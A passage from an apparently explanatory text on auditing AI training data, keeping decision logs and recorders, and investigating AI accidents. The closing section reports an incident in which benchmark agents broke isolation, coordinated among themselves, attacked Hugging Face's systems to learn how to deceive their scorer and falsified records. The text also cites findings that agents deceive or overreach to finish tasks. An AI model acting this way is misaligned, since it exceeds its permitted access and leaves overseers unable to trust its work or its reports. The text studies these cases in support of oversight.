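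A computer can search training data that is too large for a person to read. OLMo 2 1B trained on 4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) before its later stages, which would take about 32,000 years to read nonstop at four tokens a second. Banaei and colleagues searched the published training data, 8.3 tebibytes of it, for any run of at least 40 words that appeared in their candidate documents. They found and removed 156 overlapping documents. A search like this can miss shorter overlaps and heavy paraphrases, and the searcher must already have the text to look for.

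Training data held by suppliers is a harder problem. McCormack and Bendechache (2024), in *Ethical AI Governance*, found that evaluations of trustworthy AI depend mainly on self-assessment. They also noted that a business may struggle to complete the questionnaires because it knows too little about the external data its system uses. The shop could honestly answer every question about its refund agent and still have nothing to report about the language model.

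A developer may also cite secrecy when it has kept no records. An evaluator can check by first asking for an inventory that lists each data set's name, size and date, and the version of the system trained on it. An inventory reveals few secrets, so if the developer cannot produce one, the problem is missing records rather than secrecy. The evaluator's legal powers determine whether it can insist on an answer.

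### Public summaries

The least intrusive substitute for access to training data is a published description of it. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must fill in the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) before putting a model on the market. The first part identifies the provider and the model and gives the types of data and the size of the training set. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the required information a "common minimal baseline". The Commission also made allowance for trade secrets, according to ISMS.online's *What is the Content Training Summary Template?*.

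An evaluator can later hold the developer to what it declared in the summary. If the summary lists no customer correspondence but the model recites some, the evaluator can ask the developer to explain. But an evaluator cannot tell from the overall size of a data set how many wheelchair users are in it. The template also applies only to general-purpose models, so it would cover the language model inside the refund agent but not a robotaxi's specialised pedestrian detector.

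### Supervised sampling

An evaluator who can visit the developer can sample the training data. The developer provides a numbered inventory of the records, and the evaluator selects records with a random number generator that the developer does not control. The developer's staff then display those records, and the evaluator classifies and counts them without taking copies away.

If the pedestrian detector's training set were representative of the city, a sample of 3,000 labelled pedestrians would include about 15 wheelchair users. A sample of that size from the actual training set would include one or two. At ten seconds per image, the evaluator could establish in about eight hours that wheelchair users are badly under-represented, even if the labels do not mention wheelchairs.

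Random sampling often misses rare items. If 500 conversations out of 10 million taught the refund agent to give in to threats, a random sample of 3,000 would contain none of them 86 per cent of the time. An evaluator who suspects that such conversations exist should search for them by keyword or with another model.

The sample also comes only from the data set the developer presented, and the developer may have trained the system on a different one. An evaluator can check this by having parts of the training repeated. Developers usually save copies of a model at intervals, so the evaluator can choose some intervals at random, have the developer repeat the training for each one using the declared data, and compare the results with the saved copies. If a tenth of the intervals had used other data and each discrepancy were visible, 29 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of exposing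 at least one. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) says this kind of replay takes little compute but provides only a statistical guarantee.

### Tracing a behaviour to training examples

Attribution traces a behaviour back to the training examples that caused it. In the most direct method, the developer removes the suspected examples, retrains the model and checks whether the behaviour has gone. Retraining usually takes too much computation to test more than a few suspicions this way. Less demanding methods estimate the effect of removal from the model's gradients, which determine how training adjusts each weight, but these estimates rely on approximations. Reuel and colleagues list attribution to data as an open problem in the field.

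Banaei and colleagues used something close to the direct method on a large scale. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2 1B's training with the same data in the same order, except that they inserted 7,814 documents of their own. They chose each one at random from a pair of documents similar in length, source and difficulty. They then compared their model with the institute's original.

For 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, the researchers inserted one document from each pair into the training data once. The model's probability for each token rose by about 2 per cent more for the inserted document than for its partner. But scientific papers that the researchers had held back also became more predictable, by about 4 per cent per token, which was more than the effect of inserting a particular paper. This was probably because the model had learned from the many similar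 papers they inserted.

An evaluator looking for the conversation that taught the refund agent to reward threats may therefore not find one, because thousands of similar conversations may each have contributed a little. In that case, attributing the behavior to a class of examples, such as all conversations in which a threat led to a payment, is more realistic and probably more useful to the developer who has to repair the agent. However, the experiment measured how well a model predicts text, and an agent's conduct may respond differently.

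### Testing whether an item was in the training set

A membership test looks for evidence that a particular document was in a model's training data. Models tend to predict text they were trained on better than comparable new text, so the tester obtains the probability the model gives each token of the document and averages the logarithms. Because some documents are easy for any model to predict, the better tests subtract the score the document gets from a reference model that has not seen it. They flag the document if the difference exceeds a threshold set on documents known to be outside the training set. These tests require grey-box access to the model.

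Tests for whether a single document was in a model's training data are weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 language models to evaluate a strong test under favourable conditions. With 128 reference models, the test's AUROC stayed below 0.7 for models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters trained on their data only once, as is common in large training runs. For the largest model it was 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

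Banaei and colleagues used the same model without the inserted documents as their reference, which is better than any reference a real tester could expect to have. They reached an AUROC of 0.767. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of documents outside the training set, however, their main test detected only 3.8 per cent of the inserted documents. The best variant that used one threshold for every kind of document detected 8.8 per cent. If a tester screened 100,000 documents, 200 of which were in the training set, the main test would correctly flag about 8 and wrongly flag about 998.

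Repetition makes detection much easier. The share of scientific papers detected at the same false alarm rate rose from 6 per cent after one exposure to 41 per cent after four and 79 per cent after eight, though the last two figures are each based on only about 100 pairs. Detection also varies with the type of document. With a separate threshold for each source, the main test detected 52 per cent of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange after a single exposure.

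Training on a collection of documents is easier to detect than training on a single document, because many faint traces add up. Given matched documents from outside the training set, Banaei and colleagues needed 13 pairs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, at a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. With an earlier published version of the model as the reference, they would have needed 87. Niu and colleagues found the same difference between collections and single documents on the open model Pythia-6.9B. Their method detected 15.6 per cent of individual scientific papers from the training set at a 1 per cent false alarm rate. When half the papers in a collection of 100 came from the training set, it detected the collection almost every time but identified fewer than a tenth of those papers.

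A regulator could use this to protect its own tests by writing test cases in matched pairs, publishing one of each pair at random and keeping the other secret. If a later model predicted the published cases noticeably better than the secret ones, the published cases had probably entered its training data, perhaps only because the developer copied text from the web in bulk. With short test emails and a poor reference model, the regulator would need more pairs than the figures above.

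The matching is essential because the held-back scientific papers also became more predictable. A tester who compared suspect papers with encyclopaedia articles, for example, could mistake training on the subject for training on those papers. A membership test also needs a specific item to check, so it can help show that a known email was in the training data but not which kinds of customer were missing.

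### Proofs about data that stay sealed

Cryptography can be used to answer questions about data without revealing the data. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical certificate that a computation produced a stated result. An outsider can check it quickly without learning anything else about the secret inputs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system that applies these proofs to training in two stages.

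1. The developer publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint computed from the training data and the model's weights, which prevents it from changing either later without detection. It also supplies a proof that training on those data produced those weights.
2. Auditors choose calculations, and the developer returns each result with a proof. For the pedestrian detector, one calculation might count the labels that mention a wheelchair.

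Such a count would prove only how many labels contain the word "wheelchair". If the labels are wrong or leave wheelchairs out, someone still has to look at the images to find out how many show one.

The first stage takes the most computing resources because the proof must account for every intermediate value in the training. Xia and colleagues report that proving one fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion parameters involves about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total, which fits on an 80-gigabyte processor only because the software handles one layer at a time. The table combines their figures with those from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

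| What the proof establishes | Largest model tried | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| One step of full training used the committed data | 10 million parameters | 15 minutes |
| One step of low-rank fine-tuning used the committed data | 13 billion parameters | 2 to 4 minutes |
| A finished model gets a stated score on inputs the auditor chose | 13 billion parameters | About 2 minutes |

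The stage of OLMo's training that Banaei and colleagues repeated had 23,852 steps. Proving that many steps at 15 minutes each would take about eight months, even for a network a hundredth of OLMo's size. Low-rank fine-tuning is faster to prove because it leaves the large model fixed and trains only a small addition, but each proof still takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proving a run of 1,000 steps would take up to three days, which a developer could accept for an important system. A supplier that had fine-tuned the refund agent on old customer emails could prove which emails it used, but the data used to train the underlying language model would remain unknown.

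The proof in the last row does not use the training data. Liang and colleagues have the developer commit to the finished model before the auditor selects the inputs for a behavioural test, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit the test. If the auditor writes new inputs after the commitment, those inputs cannot have been in the training set. Liang and colleagues warn against treating such a certificate as evidence of a model's provenance. The two-minute figure is the sum of separate timings of the main operations, not the time of one complete run.

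Xia and colleagues also discuss trusted hardware, which is much faster than a proof but requires trusting the chip's manufacturer. For most evaluators today, a supervised sample with a few replayed intervals is probably more practical. Proofs make more sense when the law or a contract forbids anyone outside the company from seeing the records.

### Whether good tests make data review unnecessary

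A developer could argue that outsiders should test a system's behaviour thoroughly and leave its training data alone, because residents care whether a car stops for someone in a wheelchair, not how many wheelchairs were in its training images. The staged test with 100 wheelchair users measures the fault directly, whereas a count of labels only gives a reason to suspect one. A balanced data set does not excuse a detector that still misses people. For common situations that are easy to describe, such as valid claims from polite and threatening customers, evaluators would learn more from a few thousand test emails than from a review of the training records.

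The argument is weaker when the evaluator does not know what to test. With 20 kinds of pedestrian, five kinds of lighting and four kinds of weather, there are 400 combinations, and staging each one 100 times would take 40,000 trials. Counts from the training data would let the evaluator start with the combinations the detector was rarely trained on. Some of those will turn out to be harmless, but testing in this order is better than guessing where to start.

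Evaluators also need to know that their test cases were not in the training data. They can mostly ensure this by writing the cases after the developer has finalised the model. New cases do not help if the model recognises tests and behaves better in them, but the reward rules and practice tasks used in training may then show what it learned to pursue. In the search for a planted objective, the successful human teams had the training data, but they also had the weights.

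An evaluator can get much of the benefit of seeing the training data without a copy of it, by asking the developer for counts of the people and situations it includes, the reward rules with a sample of scored attempts, and a search of the data for the test cases. If the developer refuses or has no records, the evaluator can run a wider range of tests at greater expense, and should limit the finding to the groups and situations those tests included.

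## Records kept for investigators

An accident investigator needs records made during the event, because neither the training data nor a later test can show what a robotaxi detected three seconds before it hit a cyclist. Developers have to design the system to keep these records, since most of what software computes while making a decision disappears within moments.

### What a record has to contain

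To reconstruct a decision, an investigator needs the items in this table.

| Item | Robotaxi | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Camera, lidar and radar data; map | Customer's email; order record |
| Internal state | Detected objects and their predicted paths | All the text the model had in view, including its own reasoning |
| Options considered | Possible manoeuvres and their scores | Alternatives the model wrote down, or their probabilities |
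| Action taken | Commands to brakes and steering, and what the car then did | Request to the payment server, and the server's reply |
| Human interventions | Remote assistant's answers; any takeover | Clerk's approvals and refusals |
| Version | Driving software and network weights | Language model and instructions |
| Settings | Speed limits, braking delays | Spending cap, randomness of replies |

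An otherwise careful log that omits one of these can be useless for answering the most important question. In the invented log below, a robotaxi driving at 12 metres per second comes up behind a cyclist riding at 5, tries to pass and clips her handlebar.

| Seconds before contact | Detected | Predicted path | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Cyclist, 21 m ahead | Straight on | Hold speed, move 0.5 m left |
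| 2 | Cyclist, 14 m ahead | Straight on | Hold speed |
| 1 | Cyclist, 7 m ahead | Drifts 0.4 m left | Hold speed |

The cameras evidently worked, but the log omits the options the planning software considered, so two explanations are possible. The software may have compared passing at once with slowing down behind the cyclist, and chosen to pass because it saved the passenger four seconds. Or a programming error may have kept "slow down" off the list of manoeuvres, so that the software chose the best of the poor options left. The first is a failure of value alignment and the second an ordinary bug, so they need different repairs. One more column, with the scores of the options at three seconds, would have shown which explanation was right.

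If the log records the software version and settings, and the developer has kept that version, the investigator may be able to recover the missing column by rerunning the planner on the recorded inputs. A version number takes up only a few bytes, so there is little reason to leave it out.

### The ethical black box

In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight data recorder. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes a box that records all relevant data, especially the internal states of the robot's ethical governor, a module that checks planned actions against ethical rules. An investigator could then trace how the module assessed planned actions just before an accident. It remained undecided what to record, how often, for how long and with what privacy protections.

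In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) give a draft specification for a data recorder in robots that interact with people. They call it "ethical" because they think it would be irresponsible to deploy such a robot without one, not because the device judges ethics.

The box holds three kinds of record. One identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person. Another gives the number of records and the dates of the oldest and newest. The rest contain operational data, such as sensor readings, camera images, spoken commands, and each motor's commanded and actual positions. Comparing the two positions lets an investigator tell a bad decision from a motor that failed to carry out a command. Another field holds a code for the robot's decision and a reason, for example that it is turning left because it detected an obstacle. By default,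 the robot logs movements every two seconds and images every ten. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest.

Data flow only from the robot to the box, so the box cannot disturb the robot's operation. Winfield and colleagues concede that this conflicts with one of the uses they suggest, in which the robot reads data from the box to answer a user who asks why it did something.

The draft is a sensible format, but it requires very little. Only the size, date, times and checksum are compulsory in an operational record, so a log with no sensor readings or decisions would conform. The robot's version number is optional, and there is no dedicated field for the options the robot rejected. Recording every two seconds may be enough for a slow care robot. In Tempe, though, Uber's software revised its classification or prediction of the woman about ten times in under six seconds, and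 a recorder writing every two seconds would have captured at most three of those states.

### IEEE 7001

Winfield also led work on a broader standard, IEEE 7001-2021, which IEEE published in March 2022 as *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (Winfield, Watson and colleagues, 2022). It grades transparency from 0 to 5, separately for users, the public, certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) summarises the draft's levels for investigators of robot accidents. Each level includes the ones below it.

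| Level | Requirement | What it would add in the cyclist's case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | A device that records and plays back the robot's surroundings before and during an accident | Footage of the cyclist and the road |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs | Whether the sensors registered her, and what the steering and brakes did |
| 3 | The log follows an open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions | The decision to pass |
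| 4 | The log includes the reasons for those decisions | The four seconds saved, if that was the reason |
| 5 | The designers supply tools for visualising the log | A timeline an investigator can read without the developer's help |

Level 1 was easy to reach when the draft appeared. Level 3 was harder because most kinds of robot had no standard log format. Level 4 requires access to parts of the control software that a robot does not normally expose. Not every machine needs the top levels, and in a worked example Winfield and colleagues choose level 3 for a hospital vacuum cleaner because it has few behaviours and does not learn.

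A product can comply with IEEE 7001 by reaching one transparency level for one stakeholder group, so a robot with a user manual and no recorder could comply. Winfield and colleagues call a bare statement that a product "complies with IEEE 7001" misleading. A regulator should ask which level the product reaches for investigators.

*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) objects that the standard does not say how to structure the record of a single event. It argues that modern systems already log enormous amounts of data, and that the problem is what those logs are designed to preserve. The criticism is fair for a standard meant to cover both toy bears and cars, though IEEE expected others to write more specific versions for each field.

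A system can also appear to meet Level 4 when the reasons it logs are false. A planner that scores manoeuvres can log the scores it used, but a language model can only log a reason it wrote, which may not be the real one. The standard defines transparency as honest information, so a false reason would not comply, but an assessor who only checks that reasons were logged will not detect it.

### Crash recorders and driving recorders

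Ordinary cars carry event data recorders, which save a few seconds of speed, braking and similar data around an impact. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* notes that driverless cars had only these simple recorders, which showed what went wrong but not why. If a car braked late, for example, the recorder may show when it braked but not whether a person or the software was driving.

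A second device, the data storage system for automated driving, fills this gap. According to summaries of United Nations working papers on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, the device logs a time-stamped event whenever someone switches the automated driving on or off, the car leaves the conditions it was designed for, or it falls back to a safer state. During a trigger such as a collision, the device also continuously records vehicle movements and sensor information. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the working group agreed to require camera images from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it.

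What investigators can reconstruct depends on how much time a recording covers and how often it takes readings. A British paper submitted to the group in May 2026 cites an NTSB crash investigation in which the first two alerts lasted 5 and 8 seconds before a third began. A recorder that kept only the last five seconds would have lost the start of that sequence. In March the group had chosen ten readings a second over two for the next version of the crash-recorder rules, despite industry objections about the burden. At 43 mph, the speed in Tempe, a car travels almost 10 metres between readings at two a second and about 2 metres at ten a second.

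In June 2026 the United Nations vehicle forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, which require a driving recorder in every vehicle they cover (UN News, 2026). The binding version, Regulation 185, covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A UN official expected it to enter into force in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, so it is not yet binding in late 2026. Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, already requires a driving recorder for that function.

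The United States, Canada and China adopted the same provisions under a separate agreement, without mutual recognition of approvals. National law therefore still decides what a robotaxi must record there:

- China's mandatory standard for driving recorders took effect in January 2026. The government is also drafting standards for the driving systems themselves, with more detail than the global rules, as reported in Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).
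- The US federal rule on crash recorders specifies what one must store if a carmaker fits it, but does not oblige the carmaker to fit one. In December 2024 NHTSA decided to lengthen the required pre-crash record from 5 to 20 seconds.
- The European Union has required crash recorders in all new cars since July 2024.
- Germany's Road Traffic Act additionally requires an automated car to store the time and position whenever control passes between driver and software, when the software asks the driver to take over, and when a fault occurs.

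For value alignment, the weak point in these rules is the choice of what triggers recording. A robotaxi that illegally passes a school bus without touching anyone may never set off the continuous recording, even though an investigator of norms would want to study the pass. The UN group has left near misses to a second phase, and in March 2026 it was still asking how to define the term. Until it decides, outsiders will depend on what the developer chose to keep or on other people's cameras, as they did in Austin.

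### Transcripts and replay

A software agent is easier to record than a car because most of its input and output is text. A full transcript contains the standing instructions, every message, the model's written reasoning, and each tool call with its exact arguments and reply. If the refund agent's transcript includes an order lookup but omits the reply, investigators can't tell whether the agent ignored a valid receipt or the database returned the wrong customer's file. The transcript should also include messages from other agents, such as the one that sorts the shop's email.

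*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) reports that the EU AI Act's documentation and record-keeping provisions for high-risk systems do not mention agents, orchestration or reasoning.

An investigator who has the transcript and a saved copy of the model can feed the recorded text back through the same weights and recompute the model's internal activations at each point, apart from small rounding differences. The investigator can then see the probability the model assigned to "decline" when it wrote "approve", or apply an instrument such as the Jacobian lens, even though nobody stored any of this at the time. Keeping the exact model version is therefore more useful than most additional logging. The shop usually rents its model and cannot keep a copy, so its contract should oblige the supplier to retain retired versions for a stated period. The AI Act helps a little after a serious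 incident because, according to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, a provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

Rerunning the episode from the start is less reliable. A language model usually picks each word at random according to its probability, so the same email can lead to different decisions. Turning off the randomness does not always help, because servers process requests in varying batches and tiny rounding differences can change a close choice. The chance of a mismatch also grows with each step. If each of an agent's 20 steps has a 95 per cent chance of matching the original, the whole run has only a 36 per cent chance of matching (0.95²⁰).

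Changes in the outside world are a bigger obstacle to a faithful rerun. By then, the order record shows that the customer has been refunded, and the agent may decline for that reason alone. An investigator can substitute the recorded replies for the live services, but only until the agent makes a call that it did not make the first time. No recorded reply exists for that call, so somebody has to invent one. Driving simulators have the same problem, since a car that braked earlier than it really did would have changed what the cyclist did next.

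Investigators can still measure a tendency by rerunning the agent many times. Suppose the agent pays in 30 of 100 reruns of a threatening email, and in 10 of 100 once the investigator deletes the threat. If a threat never makes the agent less willing to pay, then the threat caused about two thirds of the payments in the first set, (30 − 10)/30. That fraction is a reasonable estimate of the probability that the threat caused the original payment, but it does not prove that the threat caused it.

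### Whether the record can be trusted

Every use of a log assumes that nobody has altered it. The draft ethical black box ends each record with a checksum, a short number computed from the record's contents. This catches accidental damage, but the function is non-cryptographic, so anyone who deliberately edits a record can compute a new checksum to match.

A hash chain is better at revealing deliberate changes. Each record carries a fingerprint computed from its own contents and the previous record's fingerprint. In a simplified version, the fingerprint is the last two digits of the sum of the record and seven times the previous fingerprint. Starting from a fingerprint of 0, records of 12, 40 and 25 get the fingerprints 12, 24 and 93. If somebody changes the 40 to 41, the last two fingerprints become 25 and 00, because changing a record alters its own fingerprint and every later one. Real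 chains use functions for which nobody knows how to find a second record with the same fingerprint.

Whoever holds the entire log could still alter a record and recompute the rest of the chain. The system therefore has to send its latest fingerprint to someone else, perhaps a regulator, every few minutes. This takes almost no resources and does not reveal the log's contents. Records should also carry serial numbers so that gaps are visible. A disordered log can be puzzling. In the black-box draft's printed example, a user's "Run" command is timestamped 11 seconds before the record that precedes it. This is surely a slip in the example, but in a real inquiry investigators would have to rule out a faulty clock and a forged entry.

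A chain cannot show that a record was true when the system wrote it. If the refund agent can write to its own log, an entry saying that it checked the receipt is only the agent's claim. Agents falsified records in the Hugging Face case. An incriminating entry is still good evidence, but a clean log is weak evidence, as with a model's written reasoning. The one-way link in the ethical black box protects old entries, but it cannot ensure that the reason field is accurate, because the robot's own software fills it in.

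The remedy is to have other machines keep the records. The payment server can log each refund request and the mail server each message, and the agent should not be able to change either log. An investigator can then compare these logs with the agent's own account of its actions.

Custody is a separate problem because the developer usually holds the data and has an interest in the outcome. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises UN guidance that allows a driving recorder to store its data on or off the vehicle, as long as they can be retrieved through an interface that follows a public standard. Data on a company's server survive if the car burns, but the company controls the server. Police can more easily seize data stored in the car, but a fire is more likely to destroy them, and as of February 2026 the UN group had not agreed on fire-resistant storage. Keeping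 the full data in one place and their fingerprints with an outsider addresses most of the concern about alteration, but a company could still lose the data.

### Privacy and storage

A recorder that captures enough for an investigator also puts people under surveillance. A care robot's log may contain an old woman's voice and pictures of her bedroom, and a robotaxi films everyone it passes. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that transparency conflicts with privacy and security. Their hospital vacuum cleaner logs no personal data, but avoiding personal data is harder when a system's relevant inputs are people.

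Limiting who can read the record, and for how long, usually preserves more evidence for the investigator than recording less. The ethical black box overwrites its oldest entries. German law requires deletion of the handover data after six months, or three years if the car was in an accident. The recorder could encrypt its contents with a key that only an investigating body holds, so the operator could store the log but not read it. The UN guidance restricts access to the timestamps of activation and deactivation on data-protection grounds.

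In *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, by contrast, Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues propose that companies publish anonymised recorder data, including data on near misses, so that independent researchers can learn from them. This would work well for brake pressures and software versions but poorly for the refund agent's emails, because removing a name may not hide who complained about what.

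The strength of the objection about cost depends on the system. Falco believes even a robotic lawnmower should carry a recorder, according to Stanford HAI's *Should Self-driving Cars and Care-bots all Come with Black Box Recorders?* (2021). The black-box draft's example image takes up about 300 kilobytes. Saving one image that size every ten seconds would take 2.7 gigabytes a day, or twice that in the draft's bulky text format, so a 128-gigabyte memory card would hold more than three weeks of images even in that format. The refund agent's transcripts would take up far less space.

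The objection is stronger for a robotaxi. If its cameras produced 50 megabytes a second (an invented but modest figure), ten hours of driving would fill 1.8 terabytes, but 14 seconds around a trigger would fill only 700 megabytes. A reasonable compromise is to keep decisions, scores and human interventions for the whole journey but video only around triggers, provided that the triggers include suspected violations of a norm as well as collisions. For example, the car could save the video whenever it passes a stopped school bus, though it would miss any bus that its software failed to recognise.

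## Investigating after an accident

A good log shows what an autonomous system did in an accident, but an investigator still has to establish why it did it and whether it would do it again. Suppose the refund agent, while handling one customer's claim, opened the order history of another customer who had never contacted the shop. The transcript shows the lookup, but not whether the agent confused two names, followed the shop's instructions or acted on a tendency it learned in training.

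### From the evidence to the cause

An investigation of such a case goes through six steps:

1. Secure the evidence. The shop suspends the agent and saves its transcript, instructions and settings, while the supplier keeps a copy of the exact model.
2. Fix the sequence of events. The investigator matches the transcript against the logs of the order database and the mail server.
3. State the rival causes before testing any of them, so that the first plausible story does not win by default.
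4. Test them by changing one condition at a time and rerunning the episode.
5. Trace the surviving cause into the system's design and training.
6. Recommend changes, and say what evidence would show that they have worked.

In the refund case, the two customers' names may have been so alike that the agent mixed them up. The shop's instructions may have told it to compare each claim with similar ones. Or the agent may tend to search wherever it can when a claim lacks a receipt. The investigator reruns the episode 100 times as it happened and 100 times with each change, with these invented results:

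| Version of the episode | Cause under test | Runs with the lookup |
|---|---|---|
| As it happened | | 40 |
| Second customer has a very different name | Confusion of names | 38 |
| No instruction to compare claims | The shop's instructions | 41 |
| Missing receipt supplied | Search for evidence | 4 |

With 100 runs per version, a count that differs from the first row's by up to about 14 could easily be due to chance. Changing the name or the instructions therefore had no detectable effect, while supplying the receipt nearly eliminated the lookup. Volvo ran the same kind of test when it simulated the Tempe crash with the car's factory braking switched on.

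Changing one condition at a time can mislead an investigator when either of two causes would have been enough. If the similar names and the instructions would each have produced the lookup, removing just one of them changes nothing, and the investigator might wrongly rule out both. When no single change affects the outcome, the investigator can next change conditions in pairs, though ten conditions make 45 pairs.

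The table also doesn't complete the fifth step, because it shows that the agent searches when it lacks a receipt but not how it came to do so. Perhaps training rewarded it for settling claims regardless of how it found the evidence. The shop can prevent this lookup the same day by restricting the search tool to the sender's own orders. But if nobody changes the underlying tendency, the agent may search the customer mailbox for evidence next.

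### What a machine's motive is

To an investigator, that tendency to search for missing evidence is a motive because it predicts what the agent would do in other conditions. They can attribute this motive to the agent without deciding whether it is conscious or has feelings. The attribution implies, for instance, that the agent will search less when it has a receipt and will try another route if the shop closes this one. If these predictions turn out to be wrong, the investigator has reason to reject the attribution.

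Investigators need the concept of value alignment because the same act can come from motives that carry very different risks. An agent that takes a password only to finish a hard task has no use for it afterwards, whereas one that wants lasting control would keep it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, studied several companies' agents and found that they routinely deceived or overreached to complete hard tasks or to appear to have completed them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

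Evidence of motive comes from what the system wrote, what it did at the time, and what it does when investigators rerun the episode under changed conditions. The reruns are the strongest evidence, because a model's written reasoning often omits what influenced it, and its conduct in one episode usually fits several motives. Reruns can also show that there was no motive. For example, if rewording a customer's email changes at random whether the agent performs a lookup, the agent has a collection of habits, and an investigator who writes that it "wanted" something is claiming more than the evidence supports.

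### The inquiry at OpenAI

The fullest outside investigation of an AI agent's motives so far followed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a practice program through one specified flaw. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them found ways to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face's real systems. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

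The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. They describe the terms of the investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August 2026.

| Term | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Time | Six days at OpenAI's offices, in three visits |
| Period covered | 26 June to 13 July; nearly all the material dated from 7 July or later |
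| Models | No queries to the research model; GPT-5.6 Sol available for analysis |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of their main message board |
| Staff | In-depth conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Payment | None, apart from free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |
| Publication | The investigators could describe the general scope and terms; OpenAI could redact any other non-public information |

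The two sides also agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how their reasoning developed, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the benchmark contributed to their conduct. OpenAI requested the last question, and the answer was yes. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be broken into using the specified flaw, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

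#### How complete the records were

Some evidence was lost before anyone knew there would be an inquiry. On 6 July, while dealing with an earlier problem, OpenAI replaced an internal service that agents had been misusing. OpenAI says this erased all the messages the agents had left there. The investigators saw one transcript from before that date and had to accept OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps.

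On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators tested this selection on their second visit by drawing 100 messages at random from the board. Fifteen concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators searched their transcripts for the source of each one. They found three. A more thorough search by OpenAI raised this to six, so most of the attack was still missing.

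After the investigators reported this limitation, OpenAI invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. This time they could match 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the set, although a few matches were only probable. One miss in 100 gives an upper bound of 4.7 per cent on the share of messages from agents outside the set. Any investigator with two overlapping records can use this check without relying on the developer's word that the files are complete. The check is less useful for finding gaps within a transcript, and the investigators estimate that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

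The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The investigators estimated them from points where the current time appeared in an agent's transcript, and checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

#### AI tools as readers

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but the model produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, and they admit they had to defer to it substantially. It once overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another time, it reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.

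The model also tended to accept the agents' view of events. It described one agent's disguised attempt to tamper with Hugging Face's software without making clear that the attempt was deceptive. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous", according to a New York Times report on the inquiry carried by The Indian Express. Because copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, the investigators could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them, though they noticed no case of this. Having another developer's model read a sample of the same transcripts would have been a useful check on its judgement.

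#### The finding on motive

In July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported the first public explanation, OpenAI's account that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the benchmark. Wijk and colleagues instead concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that graded the agents' work.

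Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a general way to produce the correct answers. But a paper about the benchmark had led them to believe that the scorer would also examine how they got the answers, and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. They therefore worked on ways to deceive the scorer, and many hoped to find information about it at Hugging Face. OpenAI was not running this check, so the agents could have passed by just submitting the answers.

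GPT-5.6 Sol classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or other agents' records | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
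| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

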